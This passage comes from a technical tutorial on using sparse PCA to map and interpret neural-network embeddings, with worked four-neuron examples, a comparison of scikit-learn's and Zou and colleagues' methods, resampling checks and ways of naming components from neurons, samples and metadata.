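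The user's choice of region brings in outside knowledge, so the comparison with a global map is not entirely even. Jamzad and colleagues also warn that a local projection can compress differences elsewhere in the image, and that nobody has tested how much the results vary between users. A local projection can also be applied to a table of samples. If the difference between two hospitals dominates the global map, the analyst can fit the projection on patients from one hospital and then place the rest in it, so that this difference does not affect the axes.

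## Fitting sparse PCA

The centred and, where appropriate, scaled embeddings form a matrix **Z** with *n* rows, one per sample, and *p* columns, one per neuron. Ordinary PCA of **Z** has one exact answer, apart from the sign of each component and any ties between equal variances. Sparse PCA is a family of methods that differ in where they put the zeros and may return different components from different starting points. A reader therefore can't reproduce the plot knowing only that the analyst used sparse PCA.

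### Ordinary PCA

Let $\Sigma = \mathbf{Z}^\top\mathbf{Z}/(n-1)$ be the covariance matrix of the neurons. A component with weights **v** gives the scores **Zv**, whose variance is $\mathbf{v}^\top\Sigma\mathbf{v}$. Doubling the weights would quadruple this variance, so PCA fixes the length of **v** at 1. Maximising the variance under that constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, leads to

$$\Sigma\mathbf{v} = \lambda\mathbf{v}$$

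The solution is therefore an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{v}^\top$ shows that the variance of the scores equals the eigenvalue λ. The first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second has the next largest, and so on. The *p* eigenvalues sum to the total variance of the neurons, so dividing an eigenvalue by that total gives the share of variance its component explains.

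The same components also give the best reconstruction of the data. With *K* components in the columns of **V**, they minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{Z} - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{V}^\top\mathbf{V} = \mathbf{I}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. **V** appears twice because it does two jobs. The product **ZV** computes the scores, so the entries of **V** are component weights. Multiplying the scores by $\mathbf{V}^\top$ turns them back into activations, so the same entries are also loadings. As Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021), in *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, explain, weights and loadings come apart as soon as the analyst asks for zeros, and the choice between them then affects the result.

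### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with variance 1. Neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, neurons 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.8, and every pair that crosses the two groups has a correlation of 0.3:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.3 & 0.3\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.3 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares the first two ordinary components with two sparse ones that use two neurons each.

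| Component | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 2.45 |
| Ordinary, second | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.52 | −0.52 | 1.25 |
| Sparse, first | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Sparse, second | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.80 |

The first ordinary component is close to an average of all four neurons, and the second contrasts the two groups. Each sparse component describes one group, which makes it easier to interpret. Both pairs span the same plane, so a scatter plot of the sparse scores is the ordinary plot rotated by about 43 degrees (and perhaps mirrored, since the components' signs are arbitrary).

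Making the components sparse also makes their scores correlated, whereas ordinary PCA scores are uncorrelated. The sparse scores have a covariance of 0.6 and therefore a correlation of $0.6/\sqrt{1.9\times1.8}\approx 0.32$. In real data, the sparse components usually also span a slightly different plane and capture less variance.

### Sparse weights by regression

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed the best-known sparse method in 2006. They gave the two jobs of **V** to two separate matrices, **W** for the component weights and **P** for the loadings, and penalised only the weights:

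$$\min_{\mathbf{W},\mathbf{P}}\; \lVert \mathbf{Z} - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{P}^\top\rVert_F^2 + \gamma_2\sum_k \lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert_2^2 + \gamma_1\sum_k\lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P}=\mathbf{I}$$

The $\gamma_1$ term is the lasso penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights. It grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight goes to exactly zero if any nonzero value would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty. The $\gamma_2$ term is the ridge penalty, which sums the squares of the weights. It shrinks large weights, tends to share weight among highly correlated neurons, and allows a component to use more neurons than there are samples. Together, the two penalties form the elastic net. An analyst can set a separate $\gamma_1$ for each component.

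Nobody has a formula that solves for **W** and **P** together, but each is manageable when the other stays fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Start with **P** equal to the first *K* components of ordinary PCA.
2. Keep **P** fixed. For each component, run an elastic-net regression that predicts the scores $\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{p}_k$ from the neurons. Its coefficients are the new weights $\mathbf{w}_k$.
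3. Keep **W** fixed. Take the singular value decomposition $\mathbf{Z}^\top\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{B}^\top$ and set $\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}^\top$, which is the best set of perpendicular loadings for these weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing, then scale each column of **W** to length 1.

Step 2 splits into separate regressions because the columns of **P** are perpendicular and have length 1. Minimising the reconstruction error is then the same as minimising $\lVert\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{w}_k\rVert^2$ for each component separately.

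The four-neuron example illustrates the alternation. When the ridge penalty is very large, the regression in step 2 reduces to soft thresholding. The step then computes $\Sigma\mathbf{p}_k$, moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount τ, and sets to zero any entry that would change sign. The example uses τ = 0.6 for both components.

On the first pass, $\Sigma\mathbf{p}_1$ is (1.28, 1.28, 1.17, 1.17), so all four neurons keep nonzero weights, proportional to (0.68, 0.68, 0.57, 0.57). For the second component, $\Sigma\mathbf{p}_2$ is (0.597, 0.597, −0.649, −0.649), and only neurons 3 and 4 keep nonzero weights. Step 3 then turns the first loading vector slightly towards neurons 1 and 2, because the second component now covers neurons 3 and 4. Each pass widens the gap between the two pairs of neurons, and by the eighth, $\Sigma\mathbf{p}_1$ is (1.39, 1.39, 0.59, 0.59). The first component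 therefore drops neurons 3 and 4, leaving the two-neuron pair in the table.

With τ = 0.7, the first pass would have removed all four weights from the second component. In practice, an empty component usually means the penalty was too large.

### Sparse loadings in scikit-learn

The `SparsePCA` class in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, solves a different problem. It treats the scores **S** as unknowns in their own right, with columns of length at most 1, and penalises the loadings:

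$$\min_{\mathbf{S},\mathbf{P}}\; \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{Z}-\mathbf{S}\mathbf{P}^\top\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\sum_{j,k}|p_{jk}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\mathbf{s}_k\rVert_2\le 1$$

This algorithm also alternates:

1. Start from the singular value decomposition of **Z**, which amounts to ordinary PCA.
2. Keep the scores fixed. For each neuron separately, run a lasso regression that predicts its activations from the *K* columns of scores. The coefficients are that neuron's loadings.
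3. Keep the loadings fixed. Update the columns of scores one at a time by least squares, and shorten any column whose length exceeds 1.
4. Repeat until the objective barely falls, then scale each component's loadings to length 1.

Each regression in step 2 has only *K* predictors, so it stays easy to solve no matter how many neurons there are, whereas each regression in the method of Zou and colleagues has *p* predictors, many of them nearly identical.

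The scores from the search are not the ones that end up in the plot. To place any sample on the map, including those in the fitting set, scikit-learn runs a ridge regression of its activations on the finished loadings:

$$\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{P}\,(\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P} + \rho\,\mathbf{I})^{-1}$$

The small constant $\rho$, called `ridge_alpha` in the library, keeps the calculation stable when two components have similar loadings. If no neuron belongs to more than one component, $\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P}$ is the identity and the formula gives $\mathbf{ZP}/(1+\rho)$. Otherwise, multiplying the data by the loadings gives the wrong scores.

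```python
from sklearn.decomposition import SparsePCA

spca = SparsePCA(n_components=2, alpha=8, ridge_alpha=0.01)
S_fit = spca.fit_transform(Z_fit)   # 375 x 2 scores
S_new = spca.transform(Z_new)       # 125 x 2 scores on the same axes
P = spca.components_                # 2 x 64 sparse loadings
```

The class centres the columns but doesn't scale them, and the effect of `alpha` depends on the number of samples. If the scores are uncorrelated and have length 1, step 2 removes any loading smaller than `alpha`. A standardised column with 375 rows has length √375 ≈ 19.4, so a neuron whose correlation with a component is *r* has a loading of about 19.4*r* before the penalty. The default `alpha` of 1 therefore removes only neurons with correlations below about 0.05, which leaves the components almost dense. The code's value of 8 removes those below about 0.41.

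With 15 standardised rows, the default would remove correlations below about 0.26, so it has more effect in small studies. *Distinct cerebral perfusion patterns and linguistic profiles* (Katsuse, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2025) used the defaults on blood-flow measurements from 56 brain regions in 15 patients and obtained five components, one confined mostly to the left frontal lobe and another to the right hemisphere. With a few hundred samples, the same setting could have returned far fewer zeros.

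### Sparse weights or sparse loadings

A neuron with zero weight in a component is not used to calculate the component's scores, but it can still be related to the component. In the example, the first sparse component gives neuron 3 a weight of zero, but the component's scores correlate with neuron 3 at 0.31 because neurons 1 and 2 are correlated with neuron 3.

A zero loading means the component does not help reconstruct that neuron, given the other components, but the neuron may still affect the component's score. Suppose two components have the loadings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) on three neurons. Without the small ridge constant, the scikit-learn formula gives the first component the weights (0.92, 0.44, −0.33). The weight on neuron 3 is negative because the formula corrects for the second component's contribution to neuron 2.

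Guerra-Urzola and colleagues tested six methods on simulated data with sparse loadings, sparse weights or both, and on two real data sets. They recommend sparse loadings for exploring which variables belong together, and sparse weights for summarising many variables in a few scores.

Their first real data set contained 500 people's answers to 240 questions, 48 for each of five personality traits. Five ordinary principal components explained 24% of the variance. A sparse-loadings method explained 18% with 64 questions per component, and most of its components corresponded largely to one trait. GPower, a sparse-weights method, explained 22%, but its five components used only three of the 48 questions about neuroticism. Questions on the same trait are partly redundant, so choosing questions to capture variance does little to keep a recognisable group together.

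The result was the reverse for gene activity in 27 men, with 43,893 measurements each. GPower set 97% of the weights to zero and still explained 31% of the variance, compared with 32% for ordinary PCA. At the same sparsity, the sparse-loadings method explained almost nothing. If all of a variable's loadings are zero, the model reconstructs it as a constant, so extremely sparse loadings leave the variation in most variables unexplained. Sparse weights avoid this because a few genes can predict many others.

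For a map of embeddings, the choice between sparse weights and sparse loadings depends on how the analyst wants to interpret an axis. Saying that neurons 3, 17 and 40 determine the coordinate requires sparse weights, while sparse loadings are better for saying that these neurons move with it. With scikit-learn, the analyst can compute the implied weights $\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P}+\rho\mathbf{I})^{-1}$ and report them alongside the loadings. Sankaran wanted axes that a reader could trace back to a few neurons, which is closer to the first interpretation.

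Sparse weights can also help a later classifier, although the evidence is thin. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Based on Abnormal Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, used either ordinary or sparse PCA to reduce a set of brain-connection strengths to fewer variables before classifying 89 people as patients or controls. Accuracy was 77.53% with ordinary PCA and 82.02% with sparse PCA, a difference of four people. They selected the brain regions using all the participants, including those they later held out, so both figures are probably too high.

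### What "variance explained" means

In ordinary PCA, the variances of the scores add up to the variance explained. When the scores are correlated, the variance explained can be calculated in several ways, which give different results even for the four neurons, whose total variance is 4.

| Definition | First sparse component | Second sparse component | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each column of scores | 1.90 | 1.80 | 3.70 | 92.5% |
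| Zou and colleagues' adjustment | 1.90 | 1.61 | 3.51 | 87.8% |
| Fall in reconstruction error as each component enters | 2.09 | 1.61 | 3.70 | 92.5% |

Because correlated scores share information, Zou and colleagues count only the variance in the second score that cannot be predicted from the first, here 1.8 × (1 − 0.32²) ≈ 1.61. But the resulting total of 3.51 is too low, because the two sparse components span the same plane as the ordinary PCA components and so capture the same variance, 3.70.

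The last row of the table comes from predicting all four neurons by least squares, first from one component and then from both. The first component contributes 2.09, more than the variance of its own scores, because it also partly predicts neurons 3 and 4. The order in which the components enter changes their contributions but not the total. If the component for neurons 3 and 4 entered first, the contributions would be 2.00 and 1.70.

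Adding the variances gave the right total here because the two weight vectors are perpendicular. If both components had used neurons 1 and 2, the sum would have been 3.80, even though the second would have explained no additional variance.

Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019), in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*, showed how large such errors can become. They simulated noise-free data from three overlapping sparse components, applied several methods, and added the explained variance to the residual variance, which should total 100%. For Zou and colleagues' original algorithm, the total was 177% when they used the variances of the scores and 127% with the adjustment.

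Much of the error came from the scores. Many users compute them as **ZP**, where **P** holds the sparse coefficients, which is correct only if its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Camacho and colleagues use

$$\hat{\mathbf{S}} = \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{P}\,(\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P})^{+}$$

where the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. This is scikit-learn's formula without the ridge constant. They then define the variance explained through the reconstruction:

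$$1 - \frac{\lVert\mathbf{Z}-\hat{\mathbf{S}}\mathbf{P}^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathbf{Z}\rVert_F^2}$$

With the corrected scores and this definition, the explained and leftover variance summed to 100% for every method tested. Zou and colleagues' adjustment still gave 82% for the original algorithm. The correction treats the sparse coefficients as loadings. An analyst who wants a score that depends on only a few neurons should therefore keep **ZW** and measure the variance explained with separately fitted loadings.

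The residuals cause problems for methods that find one component at a time. After finding each component, these methods remove the variance it explains, which is called deflation, and search what remains. Standard PCA deflation subtracts $\lambda\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top$ from the covariance matrix, which is valid only if **v** is an eigenvector. For the four neurons, subtracting the first sparse component this way leaves a matrix with an eigenvalue of about −0.18, which is impossible for a covariance matrix because no direction can have negative variance.

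*Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA* (Mackey, 2008) shows that this recipe is seldom appropriate for sparse components and develops alternatives. Projecting the data onto the space perpendicular to the component avoids negative variances, but it can count some variance twice when later components overlap with earlier ones. *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part II* (Camacho, Smilde and colleagues, 2021) examines the limits of deflation. Both algorithms described above fit all the components together, so they don't need deflation, but they still need correct scores.

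### Choosing the number of components and the penalty

Ordinary PCA can help the analyst choose the number of components, because it shows the most variance that any *K* linear components could capture. For the four neurons, the eigenvalues are 2.45, 1.25, 0.20 and 0.10, so two components are clearly enough. When the drop is less obvious, the analyst can shuffle each column of **Z** independently to destroy the correlations, rerun PCA, and repeat both steps many times. Components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of their shuffled counterparts are worth keeping.

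A plot shows two components at a time, but the fit may need more than two. In ordinary PCA, the first two components are the same whether the analyst asks for two or ten. In a joint sparse fit, adding a third component can change the first two, because it can take over neurons they would otherwise have shared. The analyst should choose *K* before looking at the classes, fit all *K* components, and plot several pairs. The components may also not be sorted by variance.

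A common way to choose the penalty is to fit a range of values and plot the variance explained against the number of nonzero coefficients. Widuch, Siepka and Carthew (2026), in *Insulin Signaling Functions as a Topological Switch*, did this for the activity of 13,986 genes in fruit flies of two ages after heat stress. With 300 genes per component, they kept more than 90–95% of the variance that each ordinary component explained. The first sparse component followed age and the next two followed heat. They then plotted the ordinary components of all the genes and found the same pattern, so the penalty is unlikely to have created it.

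The index of sparseness turns the trade-off into one number. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{IS} = \mathrm{PEV}_{\text{sparse}} \times \mathrm{PEV}_{\text{PCA}} \times \mathrm{PS}$$

where PEV is the proportion of variance explained and PS is the proportion of coefficients that are zero. They chose it because earlier work had found it better than cross-validation at estimating the true sparsity.

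In the four-neuron example, the two-neuron components score highest, with an index of 0.925 × 0.925 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43. Ordinary PCA has no zero coefficients, so its index is 0. If one component uses only neuron 1 and the other only neuron 3, without predicting their partners, they explain half the variance with three quarters of the coefficients at zero, and the index is 0.5 × 0.925 × 0.75 ≈ 0.35.

The middle factor doesn't change with the penalty, so for a fixed *K* the index ranks penalties by the product of sparsity and variance explained. This may not be the right trade-off for a particular network. In the personality data, the index led to 64 questions per component, while the questionnaire's design suggested 48. It is also useful to check whether the reconstruction error on held-out samples rises sharply near the chosen penalty.

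The analyst should not choose the penalty by how well it separates the classes in the plot. The class labels would then have shaped the projection, and the separation would no longer be evidence about the network.

### Local optima

Alternating algorithms improve the objective at every step and stop when neither step can improve it further. They may stop at a local optimum that is worse than another solution. Starting from the ordinary PCA solution, as most software does, also favours sparse solutions that resemble it.

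Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, give an example in which the solution depends on the starting point. They built a table of five rows and three columns, without noise, from two components with sparse loadings. A sparse-loadings method that started from ordinary PCA explained 90.2% of the variance and put one of the zeros in the wrong place. The best of 100 random starts explained all of the variance and recovered the true loadings. None of the corresponding component weights was zero, so sparse loadings don't imply sparse weights.

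They then analysed 1,800 simulated data sets with a sparse-weights method and a sparse-loadings method. For each method, they compared a single start from ordinary PCA with the best of 20 starts, one from ordinary PCA and 19 random. With multiple starts, the methods identified the zeros more accurately but explained about the same amount of variance, so an analyst who checks only the variance explained can miss a poor solution.

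The same simulations suggest that a map is easier to recover than the list of neurons behind it. When the data came from a model with sparse weights, both methods often failed to identify which weights were zero. The estimated scores were still close to the true ones, with a median similarity above 0.9 in most conditions (1 is a perfect match). When neurons are correlated, many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same scores.

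Earlier studies may have made sparse PCA look more dependable than this because, as Park and colleagues note, most of them simulated data with sparse loadings or sparse eigenvectors, which are easier to recover. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in theoretical work on simple methods that threshold the covariance matrix. Researchers have typically analysed these methods only for data with one sparse direction on top of uniform noise, and the paper gives counterexamples outside that case. Embeddings are unlikely to fit this simple model because they contain groups of correlated neurons.

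In scikit-learn, the search starts from the singular value decomposition whatever the `random_state`. To try other starts, the analyst has to supply random matrices through `U_init` and `V_init`, run the fit perhaps 20 times, and keep the solution with the lowest final objective, which is the last entry of `error_`. If several starts reach almost the same objective with different neurons, the data don't determine which neurons belong on the list.

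### Refitting on resampled data

Random starts test the search. To test how far the components depend on the particular samples, the analyst refits them on resampled data:

1. Draw *n* samples from the fitting set with replacement. If patients supplied several samples each, draw whole patients.
2. Repeat the centring, scaling and sparse PCA with the same *K* and penalty, using several starts.
3. Match each new component to the original one it most resembles, using the absolute cosine between their coefficient vectors, and flip its sign if necessary.
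4. Record which neurons have nonzero coefficients. Then compute the scores of all the original samples on the new component and correlate them with the original scores.
5. Repeat about 100 times.

Components can change order or sign between fits even when the solution is otherwise the same, so a stable solution would look unstable without the matching.

A neuron that appears in 95 of 100 refits is a more dependable part of the axis than one that appears in 40, which is too few to rely on. The correlations between scores show whether the map is stable, which it can be even when the selected neurons change. Suppose the penalty allows only one neuron per component in the four-neuron example. Neurons 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so each would appear in about half of the refits. But their activations correlate at 0.9, so the map would look much the same whichever one the fit selected.

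If the scores are stable but the neurons change, the analyst can keep the map and describe the axis by a group of correlated neurons. Raising the ridge penalty in Zou and colleagues' method may help keep the group together. If the scores also change, the axis is not worth interpreting.

These refits leave the network unchanged. They give no information about whether a network trained again from different random weights would yield similar components.

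### When to use another method

Ordinary PCA is better when nobody needs to know which neurons make up the axes. It captures the most variance for a given number of components, needs no penalty and has no local optima. It is worth fitting anyway, as a check on the sparse result.

t-SNE and UMAP suit questions about neighbours, such as whether the network groups samples into small clusters that two linear axes would place on top of each other. Distances between clusters on these maps are much less reliable. Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that such plots of single-cell data distort distances badly enough to mislead biologists. They fitted cells into the outline of an elephant and reported that this arrangement did about as well on their measures. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that the measures overlooked the preservation of close neighbours, where t-SNE and UMAP did far better than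 the elephant. Both sides can be right, since a map may keep neighbours together while misplacing whole clusters. An analyst can use it to look for groups, but it is a poor basis for measuring the gap between two classes or drawing a straight path.

Archetypal analysis describes each sample as a blend of a few extreme cases, called archetypes:

$$\mathbf{z}_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k, \qquad a_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k a_{ik}=1$$

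Each archetype $\mathbf{m}_k$ is itself a blend of real samples. Sankaran used the same form to mix his microbial communities, so it may suit samples that lie between recognisable extremes. *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis* (Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2026) applies the method layer by layer to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and reports that the archetypes were robust. Archetypal analysis explains a sample by its resemblance to extreme cases, whereas sparse PCA gives a short list of neurons for each axis.

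Sparse autoencoders and other forms of dictionary learning put the zeros somewhere else again. They approximate each embedding as

$$\mathbf{z}_i \approx \mathbf{D}\mathbf{x}_i$$

where **D** usually has more columns than the embedding has neurons, and only a few entries of $\mathbf{x}_i$ are nonzero. A column of **D** may involve every neuron, but each sample uses only a few columns. Sparse PCA has a small number of directions, each built from or tied to a few neurons, and every sample has a score on all of them. A layer that represents thousands of concepts, with a few present in any one input, suits dictionary learning better.

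A sparse autoencoder computes $\mathbf{x}_i$ in one step, with a penalty on the size of its entries. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) instead scaled up a classical algorithm that alternates between choosing the columns for each sample and updating the columns. The algorithm was competitive with sparse autoencoders on six benchmark measures for a language model's embeddings. The researchers conclude that sparse autoencoders already find good solutions to the dictionary problem.

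Valentin and colleagues also set out why small layers are difficult. One standard condition guarantees that an algorithm can identify the active columns of a sample if their number *k* satisfies

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. With twice as many columns as neurons, even an ideal dictionary could guarantee at most 8 active columns for a layer of 128 neurons, and 34 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Recovery may succeed beyond this limit, but without the guarantee. Under a standard statistical model, the number of samples needed also grows at least with the square of the number of columns, which is discouraging for an analyst with 500 samples.

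Results from biology give little reason to replace PCA in such cases. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated gene data with known underlying variables and found that sparse autoencoders did not recover these variables significantly better than PCA and two related methods. Schuster sees the advantage of sparse autoencoders in discovering unknown features and changing a model's representations along them. On real bone-marrow cells, a sparse autoencoder turned embeddings of 20 numbers into codes with 5,318 usable features. About 186 of these were active in an average cell, roughly nine times as many numbers as in the original embedding.

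## Naming the components with neurons, samples and metadata

A component's name, such as "flatness of the curve" or "hospital of origin", can be wrong even if the component is perfectly stable. The analyst can check the name against the neurons, the original inputs and the metadata.

### Reading one component

Suppose a component of standardised embeddings has weights of 0.70 on neuron 3, 0.60 on neuron 17 and −0.39 on neuron 40. The analyst can work through it in this order:

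1. List the neurons with their weights and signs, and mark any that appeared in few of the refits on resampled data.
2. Look at the original inputs of about ten samples from each end of the component and ten from the middle.
3. Trace each listed neuron to the input features that change its activation.
4. Test every metadata field against the scores.

Two samples can reach the same end of a component for different reasons. If neuron 3 is 3 standard deviations above its average and neuron 17 is 1.5 above, the score is 2.1 + 0.9 = 3.0. A sample with average activation on neuron 3 can also score 3.0 if neuron 17 is 3 above average and neuron 40 is about 3.1 below. The analyst should therefore print each of the three neurons' contributions beside each sample. If the samples at one end fall into two groups with different contributions, the component probably needs two names.

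Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, point out that the two ends of a PCA component represent opposite concepts, while points near zero represent the average activation. Samples from the middle are easy to neglect, but they show whether the inputs change gradually from one end to the other. If hardly any samples lie there, the component separates two kinds of sample, and a name that suggests a gradual scale would be misleading. Similarly, according to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), looking only at the inputs that activate a single neuron most strongly gives a partial view of what it recognises.

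People also tend to see the change they expect. Dey and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and published their own interpretations so that readers could judge them. An analyst can go further by giving a colleague the samples without their scores, their class labels or the component's proposed name, and then revealing the name. If the colleague still can't sort the samples into roughly the right order, the name is not good enough.

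For the third step, the simplest method is to correlate a neuron's activation with every input feature. In the microbiome data, this would give a grid of correlations for each neuron, covering 144 species at 50 time points. A species may correlate with the neuron only because it rises and falls with another species, so the analyst should change the suspected feature in some real samples, run them through the network again and see whether the component's score changes. This shows what the component responds to, but a separate test is needed to show whether it affects the prediction.

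### When neuron axes are special

Sparse PCA favors zero weights on individual neurons, so its result depends on the neuron axes. Ordinary PCA does not depend on these axes, because rotating all the unscaled embeddings together would rotate its components too and leave the scores unchanged.

One reason to favour the neuron axes is that many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the layer's calculation depends on which directions are the axes. For example, the function max(0, *x*) turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

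A linear step has no such preference. For any rotation **Q**,

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}^\top)(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{z})$$

so a linear output head with suitably adjusted weights gives the same logits from the rotated embeddings. The axes of a penultimate layer are therefore special only because of the function that produced it, if that function acted on each neuron separately.

In a transformer, each layer adds the output of a linear map to its input. This sum treats the neuron axes like any other directions, although training may still make some of them special, as the massive activations in the same two neurons show. Sankaran's network has this design, but each of its coordinates starts out as the abundance of one species.

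Experimental evidence suggests that axes matter in some networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched individual neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The count fell as the researchers rotated the representation further. A compensating rotation in the next layer would have left the network's predictions unchanged, so a change in accuracy does not explain the loss of interpretable axes.

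Even a neuron that is better than a random direction may be hard to understand. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more patterns than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Suppose two neurons represent an early bloom as (1, 0), a late bloom as (0, 1) and a steady rise as (0.71, 0.71). An activation of 0.71 on neuron 1 could mean a weak early bloom or a full-strength steady rise. If the patterns seldom occur together, the network loses little through this overlap, but neuron 1 has no single meaning. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore uses methods such as PCA and sparse coding to search for interpretable directions, in addition to examining individual neurons.

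### Neurons against principal components in AlexNet

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet with the principal components of its activations. They wanted explanations that are complete, meaning that they accurately reflect what a layer does, and that people can understand.

The first measure of completeness was explained variance. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components cover 80% of the variance, while covering the same share with individual neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance. PCA was bound to need fewer, because it chooses its directions to capture as much variance as possible. The comparison still shows that the neurons' activations are highly redundant, and that nobody could understand this layer by studying a few dozen neurons one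 at a time.

The second measure was the loss of accuracy after removing directions from the activations. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. This is better evidence because it involves the network's output, but the comparison still favours PCA somewhat. 42 components carry far more of the variance than 42 neurons, so removing them disturbs the activations more.

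To test whether people could understand the directions, the researchers picked evenly spaced points along each one and found image patches with activations close to each point. They showed 22 participants two versions of each row of patches, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons, and the gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. The task doesn't test whether people can correctly name the change they see, and 22 participants is a small sample.

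A principal component also does not necessarily match one property of the input. Dey and colleagues (2020) built a bank of 28 filters that respond to stripes and differ in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, whose directions need not be at right angles, recovered all three. The researchers judged the matches by eye.

### What a short list of neurons is good for

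The AlexNet study compares single neurons with dense components. A sparse component falls between the two because it combines several neurons, so it can represent a direction that no single neuron represents. The study is therefore evidence against explaining a layer neuron by neuron, but only indirect evidence against sparse PCA.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, give a better idea of the drawbacks of sparsity. They recruited 481 people to compare single neurons with directions learned by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a direction and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two further images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

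| Network and contrasting images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, lowest activations | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers added the matching because participants could sometimes solve the first version without recognising the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, participants only had to pick the image without one. Components can be misread in a similar way. If one end of a component contains only people with a disease and the other only healthy people, any visible difference between the groups will look like the meaning of the axis. Comparing samples with high and low scores within each class avoids this.

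The learned directions were not sparse in the sense of sparse PCA. Colin and colleagues measured how closely a direction **d** in a layer of *p* neurons aligns with one neuron:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

This score is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one that weights all neurons equally. The learned directions averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over two would score 0.97. The directions that people found easier to recognise were much less concentrated than a typical sparse component. The experiment covered only two image classifiers and derived each learned direction from images that activated one of the chosen neurons, so the advantage may differ elsewhere.

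Sparse components are easier to check. An analyst can trace three neurons to the input and check each one in an afternoon, which is impractical for a component with 128 nonzero weights. A short list is also easier for others to dispute. If the sparse scores correlate at 0.95 with those of an ordinary component, the same name will usually suit both, and the analyst gains a list of neurons with little change in the scores.

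The analyst can also test whether the neuron axes describe the embeddings better than arbitrary axes would, by multiplying the embeddings by a random rotation matrix, refitting sparse PCA with the same number of nonzero weights, and repeating this many times. If the fit on the original axes explains clearly more variance than the fits on rotated axes, the activations are concentrated along groups of neurons. If it doesn't, the short list of neurons is still a convenient description, but other axes could have provided one just as good.

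### Testing each metadata field

A component's neurons and samples suggest a name. The metadata can suggest a less welcome one. For a field with categories, such as hospital, a useful effect size is the share of the variance in scores that lies between the groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar s_g - \bar s)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

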